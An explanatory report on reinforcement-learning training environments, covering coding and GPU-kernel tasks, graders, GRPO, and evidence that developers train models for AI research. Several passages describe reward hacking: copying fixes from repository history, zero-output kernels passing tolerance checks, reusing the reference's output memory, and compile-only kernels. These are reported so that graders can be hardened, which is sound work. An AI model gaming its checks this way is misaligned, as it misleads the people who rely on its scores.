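# Training environments for machine-learning research, and which AI capabilities arrive first

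## What a training environment is and what the choice of environments could decide

A training environment is a setting in which an AI model practises some kind of work and gets a score for the result. The work can be fixing a fault in a program, building a table in a spreadsheet or finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the scores to adjust the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. In some environments the model practises AI research, such as writing fast code for the chips on which models run, setting up experiments or finding out why a training run failed. A model that is good at this work can help to make the next model, so it matters whether AI systems learn it earlier or later than other skills.

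The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score attempts at them, rather than text that people have written. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which the company trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since added many other kinds of task.

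### Environment, task and grader

A training environment consists of the actions a model can take and the things those actions affect, such as files, programs or a simulated website. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, formally defines an environment as a set of possible states S, a set of actions A, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the model takes action a in state s. A task adds a goal in the form of a reward function, along with a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a condition that ends the attempt, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

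One environment can therefore carry many tasks. A replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds, according to Barber and Denain, while a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another code repository takes little work. People in the industry use the words loosely, and some call a single container with a single task an "environment".

A task for a language model consists of an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt. The grader may be a set of automated tests, a comparison with a known answer, or a second language model that applies a written marking scheme, called a rubric. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the score. A task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed for a particular model at a particular stage of training.

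### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a software library for handling dates used to reject 29 February in leap years, until a programmer fixed it. The fix is public, along with the tests the programmer wrote to confirm it. A task builder can turn this history into practice material.

The developer Reflection AI did this on a large scale for its model Beam, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure. An AI agent took the repository back to the version before the repair, worked out how to install it, and wrote a verifier, the script that runs the tests. It packed everything, including a description of the problem and a reference solution, into a container, a sealed copy of a small computer system that starts up in the same state every time. Reflection then ran the verifier twice. It had to pass with the reference solution in place and fail on the old code, because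 a verifier that passed on the old code would reward a model for doing nothing.

The tests fall into two lists, defined in *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training software agents. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail at the start and should pass after a correct repair. In this example, one of them would check that the library accepts 29 February 2024. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass and must still pass after the repair, so a model cannot fix the leap-year bug by making the library accept every date. The reward is 1 only if every test on both lists passes.

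In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, each finished task is a directory containing an instruction file, a file that specifies how to build the container, and a test script. Reflection's engineers also deleted the later history of each repository, because a model could otherwise find the programmer's fix there and copy it. Copying the fix would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

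Training on the task then runs as follows.

1. The training system starts a fresh copy of the container and gives the model the instruction.
2. The model issues a command, reads the output and issues another. It might search for the function that validates dates, open the file, change a line and run some tests of its own. NVIDIA's engineers, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), allowed up to 200 such turns.
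3. The model submits its change. Reflection's system applies the change in a separate, clean container and runs the verifier there, so that nothing else the model did to its own container can affect the result.
4. The grader returns 1 or 0. In the *Rufus-Air* recipe there is no partial credit for a promising start.
5. The system repeats all this many times on the same task. NVIDIA used 64 rollouts for each of 16 tasks, or 1,024 rollouts, before each change to the model.
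6. The training program compares the scores and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces.

### How the scores change the model

A widely used rule for the last step comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Earlier methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of the group of rollouts on the same task. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

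A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the rollout's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group.

If eight rollouts of the date task produce two successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable and the tokens in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages and within limits that stop a single update from changing the model too much.

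Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. In a successful rollout of a hundred commands, training therefore reinforces a pointless detour as much as the command that repaired the library. Useful actions become more likely only because, over many rollouts, they appear more often in successes than in failures.

If all eight rollouts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1 and every advantage is zero, and the advantages are also zero if all eight fail. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, although each rollout still uses computing time. ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers observed this in *DAPO* (2025). As their model improved, it solved a growing share of its mathematics problems in every rollout and stopped learning from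 them. The researchers responded by drawing more problems until the batch contained only ones with mixed results. When they added this to their other improvements, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 42 to 50 points.

Between the two extremes, a group of N rollouts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, if each rollout succeeds independently with probability p (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, *F-GRPO*, 2026). At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that all 64 rollouts fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one success is about 73%. With 128 rollouts it rises to about 92%. These are also approximately the chances of a mixed group, because the chance that every rollout succeeds is negligible. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of rollouts needed to see both outcomes as 1/(p(1 −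 p)) − 1, which is about 50 at a 2% pass rate. The table applies both formulas to other pass rates.

| Pass rate | Mixed group in 16 rollouts | Mixed group in 64 rollouts | Mixed group in 128 rollouts | Average rollouts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% | 50 |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% | 10 |
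| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 3 |
| 98% | 28% | 73% | 92% | 50 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

These figures fit a rule of thumb that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned: a task should have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Below that level, the machine time needed rises quickly. The median rollout in Beam's training took about 12 minutes, so 50 rollouts take about ten hours of machine time, though they can run in parallel. To score each rollout on a coding task, the system must also start a container and run a test suite.

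A single success is also an unreliable training signal. When one rollout in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, compared with −0.13 for each failure, so nearly all the positive reinforcement in the update comes from one attempt that may have worked by luck. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the signal at such pass rates as sparse and noisy.

Developers therefore sort tasks by how a particular model performs on them. NVIDIA ran an intermediate version of its model 16 times on each software task, removed the tasks it always solved, and randomly discarded 90% of those it never solved. Keeping a few unsolved tasks is useful because, as the model improves on easier ones, it begins to solve some of them occasionally and can then start learning from them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and retiring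 a task once its success rate reaches about 70%.

However, a pass rate of zero can mean either that the task is hard or that it is broken. Reflection found tasks that looked difficult only because the container could not reach a website or because the memory limit was too strict. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, also traces part of the low success rates on software tasks to poor task quality. A human expert who solves the task without seeing the answer can show that it isn't broken, but this takes the expert's time.

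A developer can also use successful rollouts for supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce them token by token. One good rollout is enough for this, whereas the group-relative update needs a contrast between rollouts. Reflection began Beam's training on coding and other multi-step work this way, using filtered rollouts from an earlier version of the model, and then moved to reinforcement learning with over 100 million rollouts.

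### Where AI research comes in

Fixing a date library is software engineering. AI research includes work of that sort and a good deal more, and it helps to have a map. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers one, modelled on the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Its makers listed over sixty tasks that people perform at leading AI companies and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same phases to classify what the company's coding agents do for its researchers, glosses them roughly as follows:

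- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, their behaviour in use, and work from outside the company.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Writing a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication on a GPU or similar chip, belongs to Build. An experiment has several phases, from designing it and writing the code to launching the run, watching for trouble and interpreting the results. Research engineering, the part of AI research that builds, runs, debugs and speeds up code and experiments, falls mostly under Build and Run, with some Analyze. Choosing which question deserves a month of computing time is a Decide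 task, and a model could be excellent at research engineering but poor at that. Epoch AI concedes that its list describes how people do the work now. AI systems might skip some of these tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, or make progress by a different route.

A developer's choice of environments has some influence on what a model learns, because the update strengthens behaviour that already appears in at least a few rollouts, on tasks that somebody has built and can grade. Researchers disagree about how much this can extend a model's abilities. Plyusov and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning mainly made a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and others in which long or careful training helped it find solutions it couldn't reach before. On either view, a company that devotes its engineers and chips to one family of environments gives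 its model more practice on those tasks than on others.

From this starting point comes a claim about the order in which AI capabilities appear. It has two parts:

1. Developers choose to train models for AI research. They build or buy environments for this work because they want models that can help to develop AI.
2. This choice makes AI research skill arrive before other abilities.

The statement about developers concerns their intentions and spending. Testing it takes some care, because a company may build coding environments for paying customers and, as a by-product, get a model that is better at research engineering. The statement about arrival is true only if research skill comes earlier than other abilities because of the choice of environments. Research skill might come early for another reason, for example because a computer can easily score much of the work.

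How much the choice of environments can decide also depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a model did not train on. Beam gives a small example. The first 83% of its reinforcement learning included no tasks that involved searching or browsing the web, but its score on BrowseComp, which tests those skills, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks.

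## How far developers are training models for AI research

There is good evidence that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, deliberately train models for at least some AI research work. OpenAI has publicly committed to building an automated AI researcher and recruits people to train models for that work. Anthropic recruits engineers to build training environments for one part of AI research, writing fast code for AI chips. The evidence on Google DeepMind is weaker and comes mostly from outsiders. For Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers, the evidence concerns coding or training data in general. None of this evidence shows how much of a developer's training goes to AI research, and the order in which capabilities arrive depends more on that share than on anyone's intentions.

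### OpenAI's two deadlines

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and one of March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI wants the later system, the automated researcher, to advance both deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) under human supervision.

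A public goal with a date is about the clearest evidence there can be of what a developer intends, but much weaker evidence of how it is pursuing that goal. OpenAI's researchers work with Codex, a coding agent the company also offers to outside programmers, so any training that improved Codex for customers would also have brought the intern closer. The work the researchers hand over fits this explanation. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code, and in August high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced.

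OpenAI also qualified the goal in the same announcement, writing that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement of AI despite the benefits of automated research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI might delay or drop its planned 2028 deadline.

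### What OpenAI and Anthropic recruit people to build

OpenAI has a Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) team, named after the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In an undated recruitment page, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, the company says the team's task is to build systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research at OpenAI". Part of the job is "training models to develop missing capabilities". The company lists four ways to improve a model's research abilities: agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working), synthetic data, reinforcement learning (RL) environments and model training. Training environments are thus one method among several, and a better harness can make a model more useful for research without changing its weights.

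Elsewhere on its recruitment page, OpenAI says it wants recruits to design evaluations for research judgment (the sense of which ideas and results deserve more work), for generating and testing hypotheses, and for running long experiments. An evaluation only measures a skill, but it has the same parts as a training task, so a company that could score research judgment reliably could also train on the score. Barber and Denain quote an employee of an environment startup who estimated that customers asked for reinforcement learning environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. It is unclear from the recruitment page whether OpenAI already counts judgment among the missing capabilities and trains for it.

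On the page, OpenAI asks the team to turn "real research workflows and model failures" into data and evaluations, a duty that bears directly on the question of by-products. If an agent fails to find out why a training run crashed, for example, an engineer could save the code and logs and turn them into a task. Such a task comes from OpenAI's own research and has no obvious outside customer, so a company that wanted only a better coding product would have less reason to build it.

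A second undated page, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, concerns the team that trains the agents in Codex, ChatGPT and other products. Recruits create "ambitious RL environments" and "help steer training for our largest training runs", so their work reaches the company's main models and is not a side project. OpenAI names five public tests that people in this role have built:

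- GDPval, which covers office and professional work in 44 occupations.
- SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real software.
- SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs.
- MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions.
- PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI papers.

Of the published tests on the list, only MLE-bench and PaperBench test AI research. The list shows that the group in charge of major training runs cares about AI research alongside other work, but it doesn't show the mix of tasks used in training.

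Anthropic's pages are more specific about coding. *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), which the company first posted in June, describes a job designing environments and coding tasks, building graders that capture what good code is, running training experiments, and working out why a model does or doesn't improve. The team's work ranges from correct code and long engineering projects to high-performance code for accelerators such as GPUs.

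Anthropic advertises a job, *Research Engineer, Performance RL*, for engineers who will "invent, design and implement RL environments" for correct and fast accelerator code. The company asks for experience with kernels, model code and distributed systems, in which many chips share one job, and expects the engineers to deliver their work into training runs. This is the firmest public evidence that a developer builds environments for a recognisable piece of AI research and trains on them. The reason could be commercial, however, since faster kernels lower the cost of serving Claude as well as the cost of training the next model, and some customers write accelerator code themselves.

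A separate Anthropic team, Universes, builds environments for long and difficult tasks in very realistic settings, where a model must use judgment and cope with ambiguity and interruptions. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* role also includes getting environments into production training. Researchers need the abilities these tasks require, but so do lawyers and project managers. Anthropic doesn't name AI research as a subject of the team's work, so this evidence isn't enough to count Universes as an AI research programme.

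Companies write all these pages to attract applicants, so they have reason to make the work sound as important as possible. The pages don't show how many people a company has hired, or whether an environment that someone built was still used after the first experiment. Pay is not much help either. Anthropic offers the same $500,000 to $850,000 for Code RL and for Universes. OpenAI offers up to $445,000 for the RSI team and up to $380,000 for Frontier Evals and Environments, but the difference may reflect the seniority of the people it wants.

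### Google's Mechanize deal and other developers

Google DeepMind's purchases of training environments point towards AI research, although the information is second-hand. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the company's buying as decentralised, with researchers on different teams choosing what they need. It reports that they were mainly interested in coding and computer use, particularly environments and tasks related to machine learning. Using these would be direct training for AI research, but the analysis gives no quantities.

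In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating with Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Google would pay more than $1.5 billion to recruit part of the team and to use the startup's technology, which Mechanize could still license to others.

Google has since completed the hiring, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a September 12 article in Chinese that relays a later Business Insider report. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu lists August as his start date at Google DeepMind on LinkedIn, and more than ten of the startup's engineers reportedly moved with him. The article gives no final price, so the $1.5 billion is still a figure from the negotiations. It is three times the $500 million at which investors had valued Mechanize earlier in the year.

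The deal is good evidence that Google values people who can build training environments, but weaker evidence about how far it is training models for AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), Mechanize builds simulated settings, benchmarks and graders, and its stated aim is to automate the work of every knowledge worker. The recruits work mostly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model can learn from successful rollouts. Mechanize's technical work has focused on software engineering, where IT之家 describes some of Google's recent models as weak. Google therefore had an ordinary business reason for the deal, which was to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding.

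Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left the company that August to found Discovery Loop with his long-time colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Their plan, which is not Google's, is to automate large-scale machine-learning experiments first and later turn to other science and engineering, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

For the remaining developers, Kourabi and Patel offer evidence about their capacity to train models. Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers of training data. Other developers then largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since its launch. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Kourabi and Patel believe that the data company Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai,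 and that purchased environments did much to improve their models. These resources could support training for AI research, and coding tasks overlap with research engineering, but the evidence doesn't show that any of these companies chose the tasks for that purpose.

### What people in the industry told Barber and Denain

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, leading developers and newer AI companies, nine in calls and nine in writing. One startup founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing", meaning that developers were building more environments themselves.

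Barber and Denain give three reasons for developers to make training tasks in-house. A developer avoids paying the vendor's profit margin, keeps its training priorities secret, and in some fields, such as AI research, already employs the experts. A company that wants tax tasks has to find accountants, but one that wants tasks in training language models can ask its own staff, who also have the code, failed experiments and chips at hand. A developer can also buy secrecy through an exclusive contract, but two founders independently estimated that this costs four to five times as much as a contract that lets the vendor sell the same tasks to others.

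The market for environments is a poor guide to how much developers are training models for AI research. Vendors often don't know how customers use the environments they sell, and if developers build their most valuable research environments internally, sales figures and interviews with founders will understate this training. Some of the work does appear on the open market. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for AI research tasks such as nanoGPT speedrunning, in which the goal is to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

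The interviewees spoke more about enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a brief. Barber and Denain call these a major growth area and expect them, together with coding, to be the main direction in the near future. One founder predicted they would "explode this year" because developers look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. Many companies pay for office work, and a program can often check the result, for instance by comparing a spreadsheet with a reference copy.

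Later investment fits that prediction. In October 2026, the startup Plato raised $16 million from backers including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, to build simulated workplaces for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had already bought hundreds of replica websites for its ChatGPT agent at about $20,000 each, or several million dollars in total. They also found that coding environments were in the highest demand and that Anthropic was expanding from code into computer use and biology.

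These purchases are evidence that developers are training models for more than AI research, but they don't show that AI research is a small part of training. Office work started from a low base, so it could have grown quickly and still be small. The founders who expect it to grow may also be selling environments for it, and they largely can't see developers' internal research environments.

### From intentions to shares of training

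The share of a developer's training that goes to AI research can differ greatly depending on whether one counts tasks or machine time. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 ordinary coding tasks and 1,000 AI research tasks, with 64 rollouts of each. A coding rollout takes 12 minutes, which was the median in the training of Reflection's Beam. A research rollout takes 12 hours, because the model has to run experiments and wait for the results. The coding tasks then use 1.28 million machine-hours and the research tasks use 768,000, so AI research makes up about 1% of the tasks but 37.5% of the machine time.

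Spending on environments could be a third measure of how far developers have gone. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to buy, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and Mechanize estimated that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. Even a $2,000 task would therefore account for less than half of the combined cost. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research and development computing was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

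Developers could publish the missing figures, and in some cases they have published something close.

| Figure a developer could publish | What it would show | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, by kind of work | How varied the practice in AI research is | DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks |
| Training compute, by kind of work | How much practice the model gets | OpenAI's division of RL compute by class of model |
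| Spending on environments, including in-house staff, by kind of work | How much effort goes into AI research tasks | Anthropic's reported $1 billion for environments of all kinds |
| Share of tasks that come from the developer's own research | Whether the developer is training for its own use or for customers | OpenAI's stated aim of turning its research workflows into data |
| Test results for a model trained without the AI research tasks | Whether those tasks produced the skill | Beam's gains in web browsing before it trained on browsing |

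The compute figure is probably the most useful, and OpenAI has shown that it keeps records that could be used to calculate it. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. It reported that over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

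These three percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total, a share that OpenAI did not state. Let A be the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to all others. Then 0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A, so B is about 2.9 times A. A similar report by kind of task would reveal the share for AI research. OpenAI divided the compute only by class of model, so its figures are consistent with AI research taking nearly all of its reinforcement learning compute or hardly any.

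Sorting the tasks would take some judgment. Repairing a program that coordinates thousands of chips, for example, is both software engineering and AI research, and a developer could make its share of AI research tasks look large or small by how it classified such cases. A common scheme would help, such as Epoch AI's six phases of AI research, which OpenAI has used to sort the work its researchers give to agents. OpenAI could sort training tasks the same way and separately count those that are both software engineering and AI research.

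OpenAI also argues that governments should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Most of what it has released about its own progress concerns the use of finished models: how much its researchers spend on agents, how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed. A disclosure rule that covered only such results would reveal nothing new about what goes into training.

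## Building an environment for kernel optimization

A kernel splits its operation among thousands of parallel GPU threads. Most AI researchers rarely write kernels. They describe their models in PyTorch, a library that comes with kernels for common operations. A specialist can often write a faster one for a particular case, usually by moving less data. Suppose a network multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to the result and sets every negative number to zero. PyTorch may run three kernels for this, each writing its output to the GPU's main memory for the next one to read back. A single "fused" kernel can do all three steps before writing to main memory.

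Faster kernels cut the cost of training because a training run repeats the same operations many times. If an operation takes up a fraction f of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast, the total running time falls by a fraction f(1 − 1/s). On a $100 million run, a 1.6x speedup on an operation that takes up 20% of the time saves 7.5%, or $7.5 million.

The saving depends as much on f, the fraction of running time the kernels account for, as on s, their speedup. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) profiled seven workloads and found that the kinds of kernels that language models write accounted for between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. The median speedup they verified on single operations was 1.235x, which would save about 1.7% of the running time at the bottom of that range and 11% at the top.

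Kernel writing suits reinforcement learning because a program can check a kernel's output and measure its speed. Anthropic's job advertisements give little detail about its environments for accelerator code, but five other groups have described theirs. Some trained models to write CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPUs, and others chose Triton, a simpler language that resembles Python.

- Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to revise CUDA kernels over several turns.
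- Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, showed a model earlier CUDA kernels with their speeds and had it compare them before writing a new one.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained two small models to write Triton and concentrated on preventing gains that were false or trivial.
- Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, gave a model from ByteDance a full set of coding tools and up to 150 turns per rollout.
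- Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton at the company Makora.

All five groups tested their models on KernelBench, a public benchmark from 2025, or on an adapted version of it. The original has 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations at Level 1, 100 short sequences of operations at Level 2, and 50 complete networks at Level 3. Level 2 isn't necessarily harder than Level 1, because PyTorch already has excellent kernels for single operations such as matrix multiplication, while a sequence can leave room for improvement by fusing its operations.

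### The reference operation and the correctness test

Each task starts with a reference PyTorch program that defines the correct output, and code that generates inputs for it. The model has to write a replacement that produces the same output in less time. The task builder doesn't need to know the fastest solution, which helps because expert examples are scarce. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of the Stack, a large public collection of code for pretraining.

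Dai and colleagues took operators from two standard libraries and had a language model combine up to five of them into larger operations. They discarded programs that didn't run, gave random results, or returned nearly the same output for every input, along with any that took less than 1 ms or more than 100 ms. With very short operations, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel hides any improvement, and very long ones use too much GPU time. They also removed close matches to KernelBench problems, which left 6,000 tasks.

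To test a kernel, the grader runs it and the reference on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The outputs may differ slightly, because computers round decimal numbers and the order of the additions slightly affects the result. Tehrani and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 0.001 at any position. Dai and colleagues tested each kernel on five random inputs, following KernelBench, but Li and colleagues found five insufficient and used 1,000.

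If a correctness check allows a tolerance and all the correct outputs are close to zero, a kernel that returns only zeros can pass. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a kernel passed on 4 of the 60 Level 1 problems they examined. One kernel in their own results scored a 283x speedup while writing only 0.3% of its output.

Baronio and colleagues found another fault in KernelBench. It ran the reference first, so the new kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass. They fixed this by running the new kernel first.

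### Timing on real hardware

If the output is correct, the grader times the kernel on a real GPU. A program sends work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so the grader must wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. The grader also needs warm-up runs, repeated measurements and a GPU running nothing else. Tehrani and colleagues used three warm-up runs and 100 timed runs.

Kernel timings are noisy, like the scores of whole training runs, and Li and colleagues did much more to reduce the noise. They measured each kernel for 30 minutes, alternating it with the reference in random order. They then split the measurements into seven groups, threw out the result if the groups disagreed too much, and took the median of the group averages. When a kernel appeared to be more than three times as fast as the reference, they repeated the test on another GPU.

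Testing kernels this carefully takes a lot of GPU time. At 30 minutes per kernel, testing 16 kernels for each of 250 tasks takes 2,000 GPU-hours. Dai and colleagues set aside 128 GPUs just for testing and timing. The Makora group stored test results and reused them when the model produced the same kernel again, which avoided about 228 hours of repeated tests in three weeks. Faulty kernels crash often, so Liu and colleagues ran every test in a fresh process to keep one crash from stopping the training.

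### Turning speed into a reward

The simplest rule scores a correct kernel by its speedup over the reference. If the reference takes 4.0 ms and the kernel takes 2.5 ms, the score is 4.0 / 2.5, or 1.6. A kernel that gives the wrong output scores zero however fast it is, because otherwise the best strategy would be to return at once without computing anything.

The score also depends on the baseline. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, in "eager" mode. Its torch.compile feature first analyses the program and fuses some operations automatically, so it is usually harder to beat. The table applies the five groups' rewards to the same hypothetical task, which takes 4.0 ms in eager mode and 3.0 ms with torch.compile. For Dr. Kernel, the model's own kernels are also assumed to account for 80% of the GPU time.

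| System | Reward for a correct kernel | 4.0 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.1 ms | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0.3 + speedup over eager mode | 1.3 | 1.9 | 40.3 | 0 |
| CUDA-L1 | Speedup over eager mode | 1.0 | 1.6 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Dr. Kernel | 1 + speedup over eager mode (at most 3) + share of GPU time in the model's own kernels | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| CUDA Agent | 1; or 2 if it takes over 5% less time than eager mode; or 3 if it also takes over 5% less than torch.compile | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
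| Fine-tuned GPT-5 | σ(speedup over torch.compile − 0.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |

A measured time of 0.1 ms, a 40x speedup, is more likely to be an error or a trick than a real improvement. If the reward is the raw speedup, such a result can badly distort training. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, fifteen genuine kernels reach 1.6x and one false result shows 40x. Under GRPO, the update rule that compares each rollout with its group's average, the false result gets an advantage of +3.9 and each genuine kernel gets −0.26, so the update makes the genuine kernels less likely.

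Dai and colleagues compared their fixed milestones with a raw speedup reward. The share of correct kernels barely changed, but the model beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks with milestones and 60.4% with raw speedup. The drawback of milestones is that a kernel gets the same 3 points whether it is slightly faster than torch.compile or ten times as fast.

Choosing how much to reward correctness also takes trial and error. When Baronio and colleagues gave a correct kernel a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.3, the model stuck to safe, slow kernels. When they gave correct kernels no reward beyond the speedup, learning also stalled. They tried rewarding kernels just for compiling, and the model learned to write kernels that compiled but didn't work.

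Under Makora's rule, a correct kernel that only matches torch.compile's speed gets 0.55, and doubling its speed adds just 0.22. This helps explain why GPT-5 improved much more in correctness than in speed.

### Several turns of revision

Engineers seldom write their fastest kernel on the first attempt, so these environments let a model see its result and try again. The grader described in *MusaCoder* (2026) distinguishes compilation failures, crashes, wrong outputs, cheating and valid timings, so the model can identify what to repair.

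In an example from Baronio and colleagues, Kevin had to speed up a three-dimensional convolution followed by three light operations. Its first kernel was correct and reached a 1.06x speedup, and its second didn't compile. In the third, Kevin changed the order in which the kernel read memory, and the speed fell to 0.61x. It tried the idea again and reached 1.19x. After two revisions that made no difference, it wrote the size of the convolution into the code as a constant. This let the compiler unroll three loops, and the kernel reached 1.93x.

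A failed attempt can thus be a step towards a good one, and the reward has to allow for that. Kevin's training used four turns, and each turn's return included the scores of later ones:

Rₜ = Sₜ + 0.4 Sₜ₊₁ + 0.16 Sₜ₊₂ + …

where S is the score of a single kernel. Applied to the first four turns of the convolution example, the rule gives the kernel that didn't compile a return of 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.16 × 1.49, or about 0.60, although its own score is zero.

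The group also trained a version of the model on single attempts. Kevin's practice at revision made its kernels faster than that version's but didn't make more of them correct. In a test that gave both versions eight turns, each solved 82% of tasks, with a mean speedup of 1.10x for Kevin and 0.85x for the single-attempt version.

### What the five models gained

| System | Base model | Training tasks | Before | After |
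|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | QwQ-32B | 180 KernelBench problems | 56% correct; mean 0.53x over eager mode | 82% correct; mean 1.10x |
| CUDA-L1 | A general language model, first fine-tuned on CUDA code from other models | 250 KernelBench problems | After fine-tuning: mean 1.14x over eager mode; 50 of 250 faster | Mean 3.12x; 226 of 250 faster |
| Dr. Kernel | Qwen3-8B-Base | 8,000 examples from GPT-5, then reinforcement learning on public tasks | After training on the GPT-5 examples: 5.6% of Level 2 kernels correct and at least 1.2x over eager mode | 20.0% |
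| CUDA Agent | Seed1.6 | 6,000 synthetic tasks | 74.0% correct; 27.2% faster than torch.compile; geometric mean 0.69x | 98.8% correct; 96.8% faster; geometric mean 2.11x |
| Fine-tuned GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1,000 problems from public code | 43.7% correct; 14.8% faster than torch.compile; geometric mean 0.73x | 77.0% correct; 21.8% faster; geometric mean 0.81x |

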